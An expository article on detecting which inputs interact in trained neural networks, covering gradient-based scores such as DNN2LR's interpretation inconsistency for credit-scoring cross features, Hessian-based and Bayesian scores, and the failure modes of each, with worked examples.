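# Detecting which inputs interact from a trained neural network's gradients, and where the method fails

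## Background: interactions, gradients and attributions

Two inputs of a predictive model interact when the effect of one on the output depends on the value of the other. Statisticians have tested for interactions since the 1920s, but the usual tests require them to name the candidates first. A neural network learns joint effects of its inputs in its hidden layers during training without such a list, but it does not record which inputs it has combined. Gradient-based detection methods try to identify those inputs by measuring how strongly the output responds to a small change in one input, and whether that response varies with the other inputs.

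A debt of 30,000 euros is much harder to repay on an income of 20,000 than on one of 150,000, so a loan model that subtracts a fixed penalty for the debt and adds a fixed credit for the income will misjudge many applicants. *DNN2LR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) opens with this example and combines income and debt into a single new input that measures an applicant's ability to repay. Such combinations are useful because regulators usually require lenders to use interpretable models. Logistic regression meets that requirement, but it adds up one weight per input value, so it contains no interactions unless someone puts them in. With 100 input columns, there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples to consider.

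### Definitions and tests

Let f be the function that a model computes from its inputs x₁, x₂ and so on. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, define an interaction by what one cannot do with f. A set of inputs interacts if it is impossible to write f as a sum of functions, one for each input in the set, where each function leaves its own input out. For the pair x₁ and x₂ this means that no functions g and h satisfy

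f(x) = g(all inputs except x₁) + h(all inputs except x₂).

Their example is the function x₁x₂ + sin(x₂ + x₃ + x₄), in which x₁ interacts with x₂, and x₂, x₃ and x₄ interact as a triple. Both x₁ and x₃ interact with x₂, but they do not interact with each other because no term contains both. A triple can interact only if all three of its pairs do.

The part of f that depends on one input alone is that input's main effect. Its size depends on the choice of zero for each input. The product x₁x₂ has no main effects, but substituting x₁ = 100 + u and x₂ = 100 + v turns it into 10,000 + 100u + 100v + uv, which has large main effects, 100u and 100v, and still has an interaction, uv.

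For smooth functions, an equivalent test uses derivatives. In *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, Friedman and Popescu (2008) say that two numerical inputs interact if the square of the mixed second derivative ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂, averaged over the inputs, is greater than zero. If f splits into g and h, differentiating by x₁ removes g, which does not contain x₁, and differentiating the remainder by x₂ removes h, so the mixed derivative is zero. Conversely, if the mixed derivative is zero everywhere, the slope of f in x₁ does not depend on x₂, and integrating that slope gives back a sum of the required form. The test therefore distinguishes interaction from curvature in a single input. The slope of x₁² + x₂ in x₁ is 2x₁, which depends only on x₁, whereas the slope of x₁x₂ in x₁ is x₂.

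Binary inputs have no derivatives, so one takes differences. For two inputs that are each 0 or 1, the four-point difference is

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0).

The four-point difference can be regrouped as [f(1,1) − f(0,1)] − [f(1,0) − f(0,0)], which is the effect of the first input when the second is present minus its effect when the second is absent. It equals zero exactly when the two inputs do not interact. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, derive it as the discrete counterpart of the mixed derivative by approximating the slope in x₁ at two values of x₂ and taking the difference. If f has other inputs, the result can depend on the values at which they are held fixed. For example, if f = x₁x₂x₃, the four-point difference for the first two inputs is 1 when x₃ = 1 and 0 when x₃ = 0.

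VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, work through the calculation with lung cancer risks that Hilt and colleagues published in 1986. The risk was 0.0011 for people who neither smoked nor had worked with or near asbestos, 0.0095 for smokers without asbestos exposure, 0.0067 for exposed non-smokers and 0.0450 for exposed smokers. Smoking added 0.0084 to the risk of the unexposed and 0.0383 to the risk of the exposed. The four-point difference is 0.0299, or about 30 more cases per 1,000 people than the two separate effects would give.

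### Dependence on the output scale

In the same figures, smoking alone multiplies the risk by 8.6, asbestos alone by 6.1, and both together by 40.9, which is less than the product of the first two. The interaction is therefore positive when effects are measured as differences in risk and negative when they are measured as ratios. VanderWeele and Knol also construct two cases in which the interaction disappears on one of the scales.

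| Risks | Neither factor | First only | Second only | Both | Four-point difference | Joint risk ratio ÷ product of single ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking, asbestos | 0.0011 | 0.0095 | 0.0067 | 0.0450 | 0.0299 | 0.78 |
| Constructed, additive | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Constructed, multiplicative | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 1 |

A value of 1 in the last column means no interaction on the ratio scale. If both factors have any effect, they must interact on at least one of the two scales, so saying only that two inputs interact "on some scale" conveys almost no information.

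For neural networks, the most important choice of scale is whether to measure interactions before or after the final sigmoid, the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) that turns an unbounded score z, the logit, into a probability. Take a logistic model of default with z = −4 + 2a + 2b, where a = 1 stands for high debt and b = 1 for low income. The logit is additive, but the probability of default is 1.8% for applicants with neither risk factor, 11.9% for those with one, and 50% for those with both. High debt therefore adds 10 percentage points to the risk for applicants without low income and 38 points for those with it, and the four-point difference is 0.28. Vakhitova and Alston-Knox (2018), in *Non-significant p-values?*, describe this as a general property of logistic models, in that converting the logit back to a probability introduces an interaction whether or not the analyst specified one. With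 binary inputs, the probabilities can still be additive by coincidence. For example, replacing −4 with −2 gives 11.9%, 50%, 50% and 88.1%.

The derivative of the probability with respect to x₁ is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) times the derivative of the logit z, and σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) varies with every input that changes z. A detection method therefore has to specify which output it differentiates. Tsang and colleagues use the logit for classification, whereas Liu and colleagues differentiate the network's prediction, which in their networks comes after the sigmoid.

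Some interactions persist under any rescaling that preserves the order of the outputs. If more debt raises the risk for one group and lowers it for another, no such rescaling can make the two effects equal, because it doesn't change their signs. Epidemiologists call these crossover interactions. The logical function XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, is the extreme case.

### How a network creates interactions

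A feedforward network passes numbers through a series of layers in one direction. In credit data each row is an applicant and each column is a field, such as "occupation"; the value in a field, such as "occupation = teacher", is a feature. Liu and colleagues first sort numerical fields such as income into bins, so that all fields hold categories. For every feature the network has an embedding, a learned vector, of ten numbers in their experiments. Each unit of the first hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers in all the embeddings, adds a constant and applies the activation function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative values by zero. The next layer does the same with the results. In symbols, layer l computes

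h⁽ˡ⁾ = ReLU(W⁽ˡ⁾h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ˡ⁾),

where W⁽ˡ⁾ holds the weights and b⁽ˡ⁾ the constants. Their networks have 400 units in the first hidden layer and 100 in the second, followed by a single output unit that forms the logit and applies the sigmoid.

Without ReLU, the layers would reduce to one weighted sum, and the logit would contain no interactions. A single ReLU is enough to create one. For example, if x₁ and x₂ can each be −1 or 1, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) is 2 when both are 1 and 0 in the other three cases, so the difference across the four corners is 2. The inputs interact because the slope for x₁ is 1 where x₁ + x₂ is positive and 0 where it is negative, so the slope depends on x₂. If both inputs are always positive, the unit always outputs x₁ + x₂, and there is no interaction.

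Tsang, Cheng and Liu prove that inputs can interact in such a network only if they feed into a common hidden unit. Inputs that share a hidden unit usually do interact, but the interactions from different units can cancel. For example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) equals x₁ + x₂, which has no interaction. The result does not narrow the search by itself, because nearly all weights in a trained network are nonzero and every input feeds into every unit. A useful method therefore has to estimate how strong each interaction is.

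ReLU also causes problems for the derivative test. It is linear on either side of its kink, so its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, and any interaction it produces occurs entirely at the kink. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) therefore replace ReLU with a smooth approximation in *Explaining Explanations*, where their Integrated Hessians method scores pairs of inputs by second derivatives.

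### Gradients and attributions

The gradient of f at a point is the list of its partial derivatives there, one for each input. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes them all in one backward pass through the network. A gradient describes rates of change, but people who want to explain a prediction usually want an amount, such as how much an applicant's income contributed to the score. An attribution is a number that gives this amount for one input and one prediction.

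The attribution that takes the least computation is gradient times input, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. It extends the practice in linear models of multiplying each coefficient by the value of its variable. With embeddings, one multiplies each entry of the embedding by the gradient with respect to that entry and sums the products. Liu and colleagues base their detection score, interpretation inconsistency, on how much this quantity varies across samples for the same feature.

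Gradient times input goes wrong in simple cases. For f = x₁x₂ at the point (1,1), it assigns 1 to each input, so the attributions sum to 2 although the output is 1. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example of saturation. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, and so is the attribution, even though x is responsible for the entire output.

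Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of a signal, to the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In the saturated example with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the integral is ½ and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1. Integrated Gradients attributions always sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximate the integral.

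The drawback is that the attributions depend on the baseline. A black picture is a common baseline for images, and a vector of zeros for text, but a loan application has no equally obvious neutral version. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates this dependence with f = x₁x₂ at (1,1), where two baselines give different attributions, each correct for its own comparison. With the baseline (0,0), each input receives ½. With (1,0), the first input receives 0 and the second receives 1, because only the second has changed.

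An attribution also does not measure interaction. The function (x₁ + x₂)/2 has no interaction, yet at (1,1) with baseline (0,0) its attributions are ½ and ½, the same as those of x₁x₂. The attributions differ at a second sample, (1,0), where x₁ still receives ½ under the additive function but 0 under the product. Detecting an interaction therefore requires comparing an input's gradient or attribution across samples, or before and after another input changes.

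### Interactions in the world, in the data and in the network

Whether income and debt interact is a separate question for the world, the data and the network. They interact in the world if, for example, an extra 10,000 euros of debt would raise the risk of default more for a poor borrower than for a rich one. They interact in the data if the average outcome among recorded applicants with given values of income and debt is a non-additive function of the two. They interact in the network if the function f that it computes is non-additive in them.

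An interaction in the data can differ from the one in the world. Suppose a bank lends large sums to poor applicants only when a relative guarantees the loan, and does not record the guarantee. Debt will then look less risky for poor applicants in the data than it is in the world. Attributions computed from a model do not correct this error. Sarpong and Commey point out that gradient-based attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that researchers rarely state these assumptions.

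Friedman and Popescu write that one can infer the interactions in the true relationship from those in a model to the extent that the model represents that relationship accurately, but they also show that accurate prediction is not enough. When two inputs are highly correlated, an interaction between them in the model can replace a curved main effect of one. Suppose income and tax paid rise and fall together in the training data, and the risk depends on the square of income alone. A model that multiplies income by tax may then predict just as well as one that squares income. A correct detector will find the interaction in that model, even though the true relationship has none. Friedman and Popescu call such interactions spurious and advise against reporting them when the aim is to understand the process behind the data.

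## The detection procedure step by step

DNN2LR ("deep neural network to logistic regression") uses a trained neural network to choose which combinations of fields to give a logistic regression as extra inputs. Zhaocheng Liu, Qiang Liu, Haoli Zhang and Yuntian Chen described it in 2020 for tabular data in general, then applied it to credit scoring with Jun Zhu. Liu, Liu and colleagues presented *Mining Cross Features for Financial Credit Risk Assessment*, on the same subject, at a conference in November 2021.

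The extra inputs are cross features. "Gender = female" and "occupation = teacher" are each 1 or 0 for a given applicant, and their cross feature "female and teacher" is 1 only if both are. Crossing the fields "gender" and "occupation" gives one cross feature for every combination of values, so two genders and 20 occupations give 40. A logistic regression with a separate weight for each of the 40 can represent any joint effect of gender and occupation on the logit, and a reader can still look up every weight. The hard part is choosing which fields to cross. DNN2LR first scores every feature in every sample for signs of interaction and turns the scores into a short list of candidate combinations. It then fits a logistic regression with all the candidates and keeps those that improve its predictions.

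### The score

The starting point is the local interpretation, which is gradient times input applied to an embedding. For sample k and field i, let eₖᵢ be the embedding of the feature that the sample has in that field, and let ŷₖ be the network's prediction. Liu and colleagues define

local interpretation = wₖᵢ · eₖᵢ, where wₖᵢ = ∂ŷₖ/∂eₖᵢ.

The dot stands for the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. A ReLU network's logit is a linear function of the embeddings within any region where the same hidden units are active. Liu and colleagues therefore treat the network as a large collection of linear classifiers and wₖᵢ as the weights of the classifier that applies near sample k.

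The comparison value is the global interpretation. It uses the same embedding but replaces the gradient by its average over all samples that share the feature:

w̄ₖᵢ = (1/n) × the sum of wₘᵢ over the n samples m that have the same feature in field i as sample k,

global interpretation = w̄ₖᵢ · eₖᵢ.

The interpretation inconsistency is the squared difference between the two:

dₖᵢ = (wₖᵢ · eₖᵢ − w̄ₖᵢ · eₖᵢ)².

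Suppose each embedding has two numbers instead of ten, "occupation = teacher" has the embedding (0.5, −1), and three applicants are teachers. The gradients for their occupation are (0.4, 0.1), (0.8, 0.1) and (0.6, −0.2), so the local interpretations are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The average gradient is (0.6, 0), so the global interpretation is 0.3, and the three inconsistencies are 0.04, 0 and 0.04. Being a teacher raises the third applicant's predicted risk five times as much as the first's, and something else about these applicants must account for the difference. The second applicant's inconsistency is zero because the effect for that applicant equals the average.

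All samples in such a group have the same embedding, so the mean of their inconsistencies is the variance of their local interpretations. This variance is too small for rare features, because the method compares each sample's gradient with an average that includes that gradient. If only two samples share a feature, the expected score is half that of a very large group, and a feature that occurs once always scores zero. This matters for finely binned numbers, because Liu and colleagues sort numerical fields into 10, 100 and 1,000 bins, and many of the 1,000 bins will hold few samples in a small dataset.

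One version of the 2020 paper defines the score using the absolute value of the difference instead of the square. This doesn't affect the later steps, which use only the order of the scores. That version also averages the gradient over all samples in the field instead of separately for each feature, which can make a curved main effect look like an interaction. For example, take the function x² + z, which has no interaction, and let x be 1 in half the samples and 3 in the other half. The gradient for x is 2 in the first half and 6 in the second, so the average over the whole field is 4. The squared differences are then ((2 − 4) × 1)² = 4 and ((6 − 4) × 3)² = 36. With separate averages for x = 1 and x = 3, both scores are zero.

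### Lemma 1

Liu and colleagues justify the score with Lemma 1. If a feature does not interact with other features, its gradient is the same in every sample that contains it, so its interpretation inconsistency is zero. If it does interact, its gradient depends on the other features and varies between samples.

The argument uses the same differentiation as the test with mixed derivatives. If field i does not interact with any other field, one can write the network's output as

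f = g(eᵢ) + h(all other embeddings).

Differentiating with respect to eᵢ removes h and leaves the gradient of g, which depends only on eᵢ. Samples with the same feature have the same eᵢ and therefore the same gradient, so each sample's gradient equals the average over those samples. If no split into g and h exists, the gradient with respect to eᵢ must change with at least one other embedding, and samples that differ in that embedding can have different local interpretations.

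The first half of the lemma holds exactly, but only for the output being differentiated. Here that output is the probability, so the scores can be nonzero even when the logit is additive. The second half depends on the samples, and it can fail if the gradient varies only at combinations of input values that no sample contains.

The idea is older than DNN2LR and does not require a neural network. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) uses it in a diagnostic plot for any predictive model. The plot has one curve per sample, which shows the slope of the prediction as one input varies over its whole range and the sample's other inputs stay fixed. The curves coincide if the input does not interact with the others and spread apart if it does, and their standard deviation at each value shows where the interaction occurs. For example, in a random forest that predicts the median home price of census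 tracts in Boston, the slope for the age of the homes is close to zero in all tracts up to an age of about 60. Above 60, it is positive for some tracts and negative for others. The average prediction barely changes with age, so anyone who looked only at the average would conclude that age hardly matters.

DNN2LR measures the same spread with far less computation, since it uses each feature's gradient only in the samples where the feature occurs. One backward pass per sample gives the gradients for all fields. Because the score uses only actual samples, it also leaves out regions without data, into which the curves can extend. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* includes a small neural network trained on the ratings of 5,000 white wines. For wines low in alcohol, the predicted rating falls as pH rises and then begins to climb, but the climb lies entirely in a range of pH where the data contain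 no such wines.

### Absolute and relative differences

The score uses the absolute difference between a feature's contribution and its average contribution, not the difference relative to that average. Suppose one feature contributes 0.001 to the prediction in half of its samples and 0.003 in the other half, and another contributes 0.4 and 0.6. The first deviates from its average by 50% and the second by 20%, so a relative measure would rank the first higher. The squared absolute differences are 0.000001 and 0.01, so the second feature scores 10,000 times higher. Liu and colleagues prefer the absolute difference because local interpretations measure contributions to the prediction, and features that contribute little are unlikely to produce useful cross features.

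This is a sensible choice for a method that aims to improve predictions, though it can make the method miss weak interactions. It also avoids a technical problem with relative differences. In a pure product such as x₁x₂, with both inputs equally likely to be −1 or 1, each input's average contribution is exactly zero, so a relative difference would require dividing by zero even though the inputs clearly interact.

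### From scores to candidate combinations

Liu and colleagues reserve a fifth of the training data for validation. They arrange the scores in a matrix D with one row per validation sample and one column per field. With 20,000 validation samples and 100 fields, D has two million entries.

The method then keeps the largest entries in D. It sets an entry to 1 if it is at least the (1 − η) quantile of all entries, and to 0 otherwise, so η is the share that passes. In the credit paper, η is 5%. For the 2020 paper, Liu and colleagues tried values from 0.1% to 10% and report that 3.3% worked best in one set of experiments. At 5%, 100,000 of the two million entries pass, an average of five per sample. Because one threshold applies to the whole matrix, the passing entries can be spread very unevenly across samples. An applicant whose features all have typical effects may have none, while an unusual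 applicant may have 20.

The quantile threshold keeps the highest scores without testing whether any of them is large enough to indicate an interaction, so about 5% of the entries pass even if the network is almost perfectly additive and all the scores are tiny. The method relies on later steps to discard these entries.

The next step is to count, for each combination of two or more fields, the applicants for whom all of those fields pass. Suppose that among four applicants, income, debt and age pass for the first, income and debt for the second, income, debt and region for the third, and only age for the fourth. The pair (income, debt) then has a count of 3. The pairs (income, age), (debt, age), (income, region) and (debt, region) each have a count of 1, as do the triples (income, debt, age) and (income, debt, region). The fourth applicant does not add to any count because only one field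 passes.

Liu and colleagues count combinations of two, three and four fields because they consider larger ones rarely useful. A sample in which five fields pass contributes 10 pairs, 10 triples and 5 quadruples. If 20 fields pass, it contributes 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 4,845 quadruples, so a few samples with many large scores can produce most of the combinations that occur. Ranking by frequency limits the influence of those samples, since a combination has to recur in many samples to reach the top. It also favours pairs, because three fields cannot pass together more often than any two of them do, so a triple never ranks above the pairs it contains.

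The most frequent combinations form the candidate set. Liu and colleagues varied its size from one to five times the number of fields and found that two or three times was usually enough for the logistic regression to predict better than the network. For 100 fields, this means keeping 200 or 300 of the 4,087,875 possible pairs, triples and quadruples, which is fewer than one in 13,000.

### An example with three fields

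The whole calculation can be done by hand for the function

f = e₁e₂ + e₃,

where each field has two features and each embedding is a single number, −1 or 1. Fields 1 and 2 interact, and field 3 acts alone. The gradients are e₂ for field 1, e₁ for field 2 and 1 for field 3. Multiplying each by its own embedding gives local interpretations of e₁e₂, e₁e₂ and e₃.

Four of the eight possible samples have e₁ = 1. e₂ is 1 in two of these and −1 in the other two, so the average gradient for the feature e₁ = 1 is zero. The same holds for e₁ = −1 and for both features of field 2. The gradient for field 3 is always 1, so its average is also 1.

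| e₁ | e₂ | e₃ | f | Local interpretations of fields 1, 2, 3 | Inconsistencies of fields 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1, 1, −1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1, −1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1, −1, −1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1, −1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −2 | −1, −1, −1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
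| −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1, 1, −1 | 1, 1, 0 |

The local interpretation of field 3 is as large as those of the other two fields in every sample, and it changes sign just as often. But it changes only with the field's own value, so its inconsistency is always zero. Of the 24 entries in the matrix, 16 equal 1 and eight equal 0. With η at 5%, the quantile is 1. Entries equal to the quantile pass, so all 16 are kept. The pair (1, 2) has a count of eight, and no other combination occurs. A linear model with the cross features of fields 1 and 2 can reproduce f exactly, with a weight of 1 for the two combinations with equal signs, −1 for the two with opposite signs, and the original weights for field 3.

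The counts do not always determine how many fields an interaction involves. For f = e₁e₂e₃, every local interpretation is e₁e₂e₃, every average is zero and every inconsistency is 1, so all three pairs and the triple have a count of eight. Only the triple is useful for prediction, because f averages to zero when any two fields are held fixed. The logistic regression therefore has to distinguish the triple from the pairs.

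### Finding the partner

An inconsistency score belongs to a single field and shows that the field's effect depends on something else in the sample, but not on what. Changing the example to f = e₁e₃ + e₂, so that field 1 interacts with field 3 instead of field 2, leaves field 1's scores at 1 in every row. DNN2LR finds the partner only because field 3's scores are now large in the same rows. This inference from co-occurrence can pair the wrong fields when several interactions are strong in the same samples.

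Co-occurrence can also be rare when two fields do interact, because one interaction can look very different from its two sides. A simulation in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* uses three inputs drawn evenly from the range −1 to 1 and the formula

Y = 0.2X₁ − 5X₂ + 10X₂ (only if X₃ ≥ 0) + noise.

The slope for X₂ is −5 when X₃ is negative and 5 otherwise, so it varies strongly at every value of X₂. The slope for X₃ is zero everywhere except at the jump. In a boosted-tree model fitted to such data, it varies only where X₃ is between about −0.025 and 0.025, which covers 2.5% of the samples. If DNN2LR's count were applied directly to these slopes, X₂ could pass in all samples, but the pair (X₂, X₃) could pass only in that 2.5%. Binning gives the values on either side of the jump separate embeddings, but the gradient at each embedding still measures only the effect of small changes around it.

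A more direct way to find a partner from the same gradients is to split the samples by a second field and check whether the spread disappears within each group. In the example f = e₁e₂ + e₃, the gradient for field 1 is always 1 among samples with e₂ = 1 and always −1 among those with e₂ = −1, so splitting on field 2 removes all of the variation, while splitting on field 3 removes none. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* does this for the Boston homes by colouring each tract's curve according to whether its homes have more rooms than the median. The curves for tracts above the median mostly rise with age and the others mostly fall, which identifies the number of rooms as a partner of age.

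*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) turns the sorting into an algorithm, GADGET, which splits the data at the values that most reduce the differences between samples in a feature's effect. For a jump such as the one at X₃ = 0, a split at zero should remove almost all of the variation. But a model that has learned the jump imprecisely has steep slopes on both sides of it, and these remain after the split. GADGET therefore compares the slopes near the split point with the other slopes in each subgroup. If those near the split vary at least twice as much, it replaces them with random draws that have the mean and variance of the others.

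Other scores are defined directly for pairs of inputs. *REPID* (2022) lists two that use partial dependence, the average prediction when one sets an input to the same value in all samples. Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic measures how far the joint partial dependence of two inputs departs from the sum of their separate ones. Greenwell's interaction index holds one input at a fixed value, measures how much the prediction varies with the other, and compares the results for different fixed values. Both need a separate calculation for each pair, which means 4,950 calculations for 100 fields, and each calculation requires many predictions. DNN2LR avoids these calculations by scoring fields instead of pairs, but the field scores don't identify which fields belong together, so grouping them involves guesswork.

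### Selecting the final cross features

Liu and colleagues designed the last stage as a simplification of *AutoCross* (2019), a tool that the company 4Paradigm supplies to banks, hospitals and internet firms. AutoCross works without a neural network. It begins with all pairs of fields, selects the one that most improves a logistic regression, and builds larger combinations from those already selected. To save time it evaluates the candidates on small batches of data, in rounds that use one batch, then two, then four, and so on. For t candidates this takes at least

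1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(r−1) = 2^r − 1 batches,

where r is the base-2 logarithm of t, rounded up. With 100 fields there are 4,950 pairs, so r is 13 and AutoCross needs 8,191 batches. A training set of 100,000 applicants then leaves about 12 applicants per batch. Liu and colleagues argue that so little data cannot give reliable results, and that the choice of combinations becomes partly random in datasets with many fields. Building up from pairs also has a blind spot. For e₁e₂e₃ no pair is of any use for prediction, so the search has no reason to select the pair that would lead it to the triple.

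Such shortcuts are unnecessary with a list of only 200 or 300 candidates. DNN2LR fits one logistic regression on the full training set, using all the original fields and all the candidates. With 100 original fields and 300 candidates, the model has 400 fields, and Liu and colleagues estimate that its training time is of the same order as with the original fields alone.

The method then selects from the candidates by prediction AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case, such as a borrower who defaulted, above a randomly chosen negative one. It proceeds as follows:

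1. Compute each validation sample's logit from the weights of the original fields only, and record the AUC.
2. For each candidate, add its weights to the logits and compute the AUC again.
3. Keep the candidate with the highest AUC if that is above the recorded value, and make its logits and AUC the new starting point.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the remaining candidates until none of them raises the AUC.

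Suppose the AUC is 0.720 at the start, 0.741 after adding (income, debt), and 0.738 after adding (income, debt, age) instead. The method keeps the pair. If adding the triple as well then gives 0.740, the method rejects the triple, although it would have clearly improved the AUC on its own. The selection therefore removes candidates that largely repeat one another, as pairs and triples from one group of fields tend to do. It is fast because the weights stay fixed, so each trial requires only an addition and a new ranking of the samples. Liu and colleagues also run the trials in parallel.

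The fixed weights can also lead the selection to accept pairs of inputs that do not interact. Cross features can represent main effects as well as interactions, and the joint fit splits each main effect between the original inputs and the cross features. Liu and colleagues encourage this split by penalizing the sum of the squared weights when they train the regression. Suppose being a teacher lowers the logit by 0.9 for men and women alike. The model could give "teacher" a weight of −0.9 and the cross features "female and teacher" and "male and teacher" weights of zero, for a sum of squares of 0.81. Weights of −0.6 for "teacher" and −0.3 for each cross feature give the same predictions with a sum of squares of 0.54. Step 1 of the selection then starts from a model that is missing a third of the teacher effect. Adding the cross features of gender and occupation restores it and can raise the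 AUC, even though gender and occupation do not interact.

The procedure also sets no minimum gain for a candidate to enter the final set. With 300 candidates and a few thousand validation samples, some will raise the AUC slightly by chance. A stricter check would refit the regression without each selected combination and compare the two models on new data. An unnecessary cross feature does little harm to a lender who wants accurate predictions from a readable model. It matters more to someone who reads the final set as a list of the network's interactions, because a combination can improve the logistic regression for reasons other than an interaction in the network.

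## Scores from second derivatives and from network weights

A mixed second derivative involves two inputs, so a score built on it identifies both partners in an interaction. With DNN2LR, one can only infer the partners from fields that pass its threshold together. Second derivatives take more computation than gradients, however. One backward pass gives the gradients for all inputs, but the full Hessian takes about one further pass per input because each pass gives only one row. With 100 inputs, scoring all 4,950 pairs takes about 100 passes per sample. Using the network's weights takes less computation because they are fixed after training, so one can score every pair without running the network.

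### The Hessian at the input

In the regression model y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₁₂x₁x₂, the mixed second derivative is β₁₂ everywhere, so evaluating it at one point is enough. In a neural network this derivative varies from sample to sample, so a single score per pair requires some kind of average. Cui, Marttinen and Kaski show in *Learning Global Pairwise Interactions with Bayesian Neural Networks* that the obvious averages fail in opposite ways.

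Suppose the mixed derivative for income and debt is 0.4 for half the applicants and −0.4 for the other half. The average of the absolute values is 0.4, but the absolute value of the average is 0. If the two halves are young and old applicants, the interaction is real and changes sign with age, so the score of 0 is a false negative. If the values are random errors left over from training, there is no interaction, and the score of 0.4 is a false positive. Averaging absolute values therefore produces more false positives and fewer false negatives than taking the absolute value of the average.

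Cui and colleagues' compromise is to sort the samples into groups of similar inputs with a clustering algorithm and average within each group first:

score = sum over groups of (share of samples in the group) × |average of ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ in the group|.

If young and old applicants end up in separate groups, the score is 0.4. Random errors largely cancel within each group, so errors alone give a score close to zero. The formula gives the absolute value of the average when there is only one group, and the average of the absolute values when each group holds one sample. Cui and colleagues add groups until the ranking of the pairs stops changing much. They used 11 groups in one set of simulations.

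To decide which scores are large enough, they use a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution for its weights instead of a single value for each. They sample weights from this distribution by randomly switching off hidden units, compute each pair's score for every sample, and accept a pair if its mean score is more than two standard deviations above zero.

This test becomes easier to pass as the number of groups grows, because absolute values cannot cancel. Suppose that a pair does not interact and that its average derivative in each group is just noise, normally distributed around zero across the draws. The mean of the absolute value is then about 1.3 times the standard deviation of the absolute value, so with one group the pair correctly fails. Averaging over three equal groups with independent noise leaves the mean unchanged but divides the standard deviation by √3,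 so the ratio rises to 2.3 and the pair passes. In practice all groups share the same draw of the weights, so their errors are probably correlated and the effect is weaker.

Cui and colleagues also prove that the error in the scores is at most proportional to the network's prediction error, provided that the network and the true function have bounded slopes. Such a guarantee is plausible for large groups but cannot hold for groups of one sample. For example, adding 0.01 · sin(10x₁) · sin(10x₂) to a network's output changes each prediction by at most 0.01, so the network would predict almost as well as before. But it changes the mixed derivative by cos(10x₁) · cos(10x₂), which reaches 1, as large as the mixed derivative of x₁x₂.

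Main effects are another source of error because they are often much larger than the interactions, and a small network may learn little else. Cui and colleagues therefore add a linear regression to the network's output and train the two together, so the network can specialize in what the regression cannot represent.

Averaging over all samples takes a lot of computation for triples, which require third derivatives. In *Explaining Local, Global, And Higher-Order Interactions In Deep Learning*, Lerman, Venuto and colleagues present T-NID, which uses only four samples. Three are the samples closest to the mean, the minimum and the mode of the data, and the fourth is chosen at random. This combination worked best in a search over synthetic datasets. T-NID also limits the number of triples by building them only from the highest-scoring pairs. Four samples can easily miss an interaction that occurs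 in a small part of the data.

### The zero Hessian of ReLU networks

A ReLU creates interactions only at its kink, so the Hessian does not detect them at almost any sample. For example, f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) equals 1 at (1,1) and 0 at the other three corners, so its four-point difference is 1, but its mixed second derivative at (1,1) is zero. More samples do not help, because almost none of them lie on the kink, the line x₁ + x₂ = 1. *SmoothHess* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2023) points out that averaging the Hessian over random points near each sample fails for the same reason.

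A sigmoid at the output makes the second derivatives nonzero, but they then measure something else. Wherever the logit z is linear in the inputs,

∂²σ(z)/∂x₁∂x₂ = σ″(z) × ∂z/∂x₁ × ∂z/∂x₂.

In a ReLU classifier, the mixed second derivative of the sigmoid output is the sigmoid's second derivative times the logit's gradients with respect to the two inputs. For the additive logit z = x₁ + x₂, it is 0.08 at z = −2. In any one sample, the pairs with the largest gradients get the largest scores, whether or not they interact in the logit. Lerman and colleagues replace ReLU in regression networks but rely on softmax, the multiclass counterpart of the sigmoid, to make classifiers differentiable. Their score would have the same defect in a ReLU classifier.

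A common remedy is to replace every ReLU in the trained network with the SoftPlus function,

s(z) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz)),

a smooth curve that approaches ReLU as β increases. Janizek and colleagues print the exponent with a minus sign, which would mirror the curve. The network keeps its weights and needs no retraining, and for large β its outputs and gradients hardly change.

The second derivative of SoftPlus is a bump of height β/4 at z = 0 that narrows as β increases. A sample's score therefore depends on its distance from the kink. In the example, the mixed derivative at (1,1) is 0.197 for β = 1 but only 0.00045 for β = 10. Increasing β brings the smooth network closer to the original but also removes the interaction again, except in samples very close to a kink.

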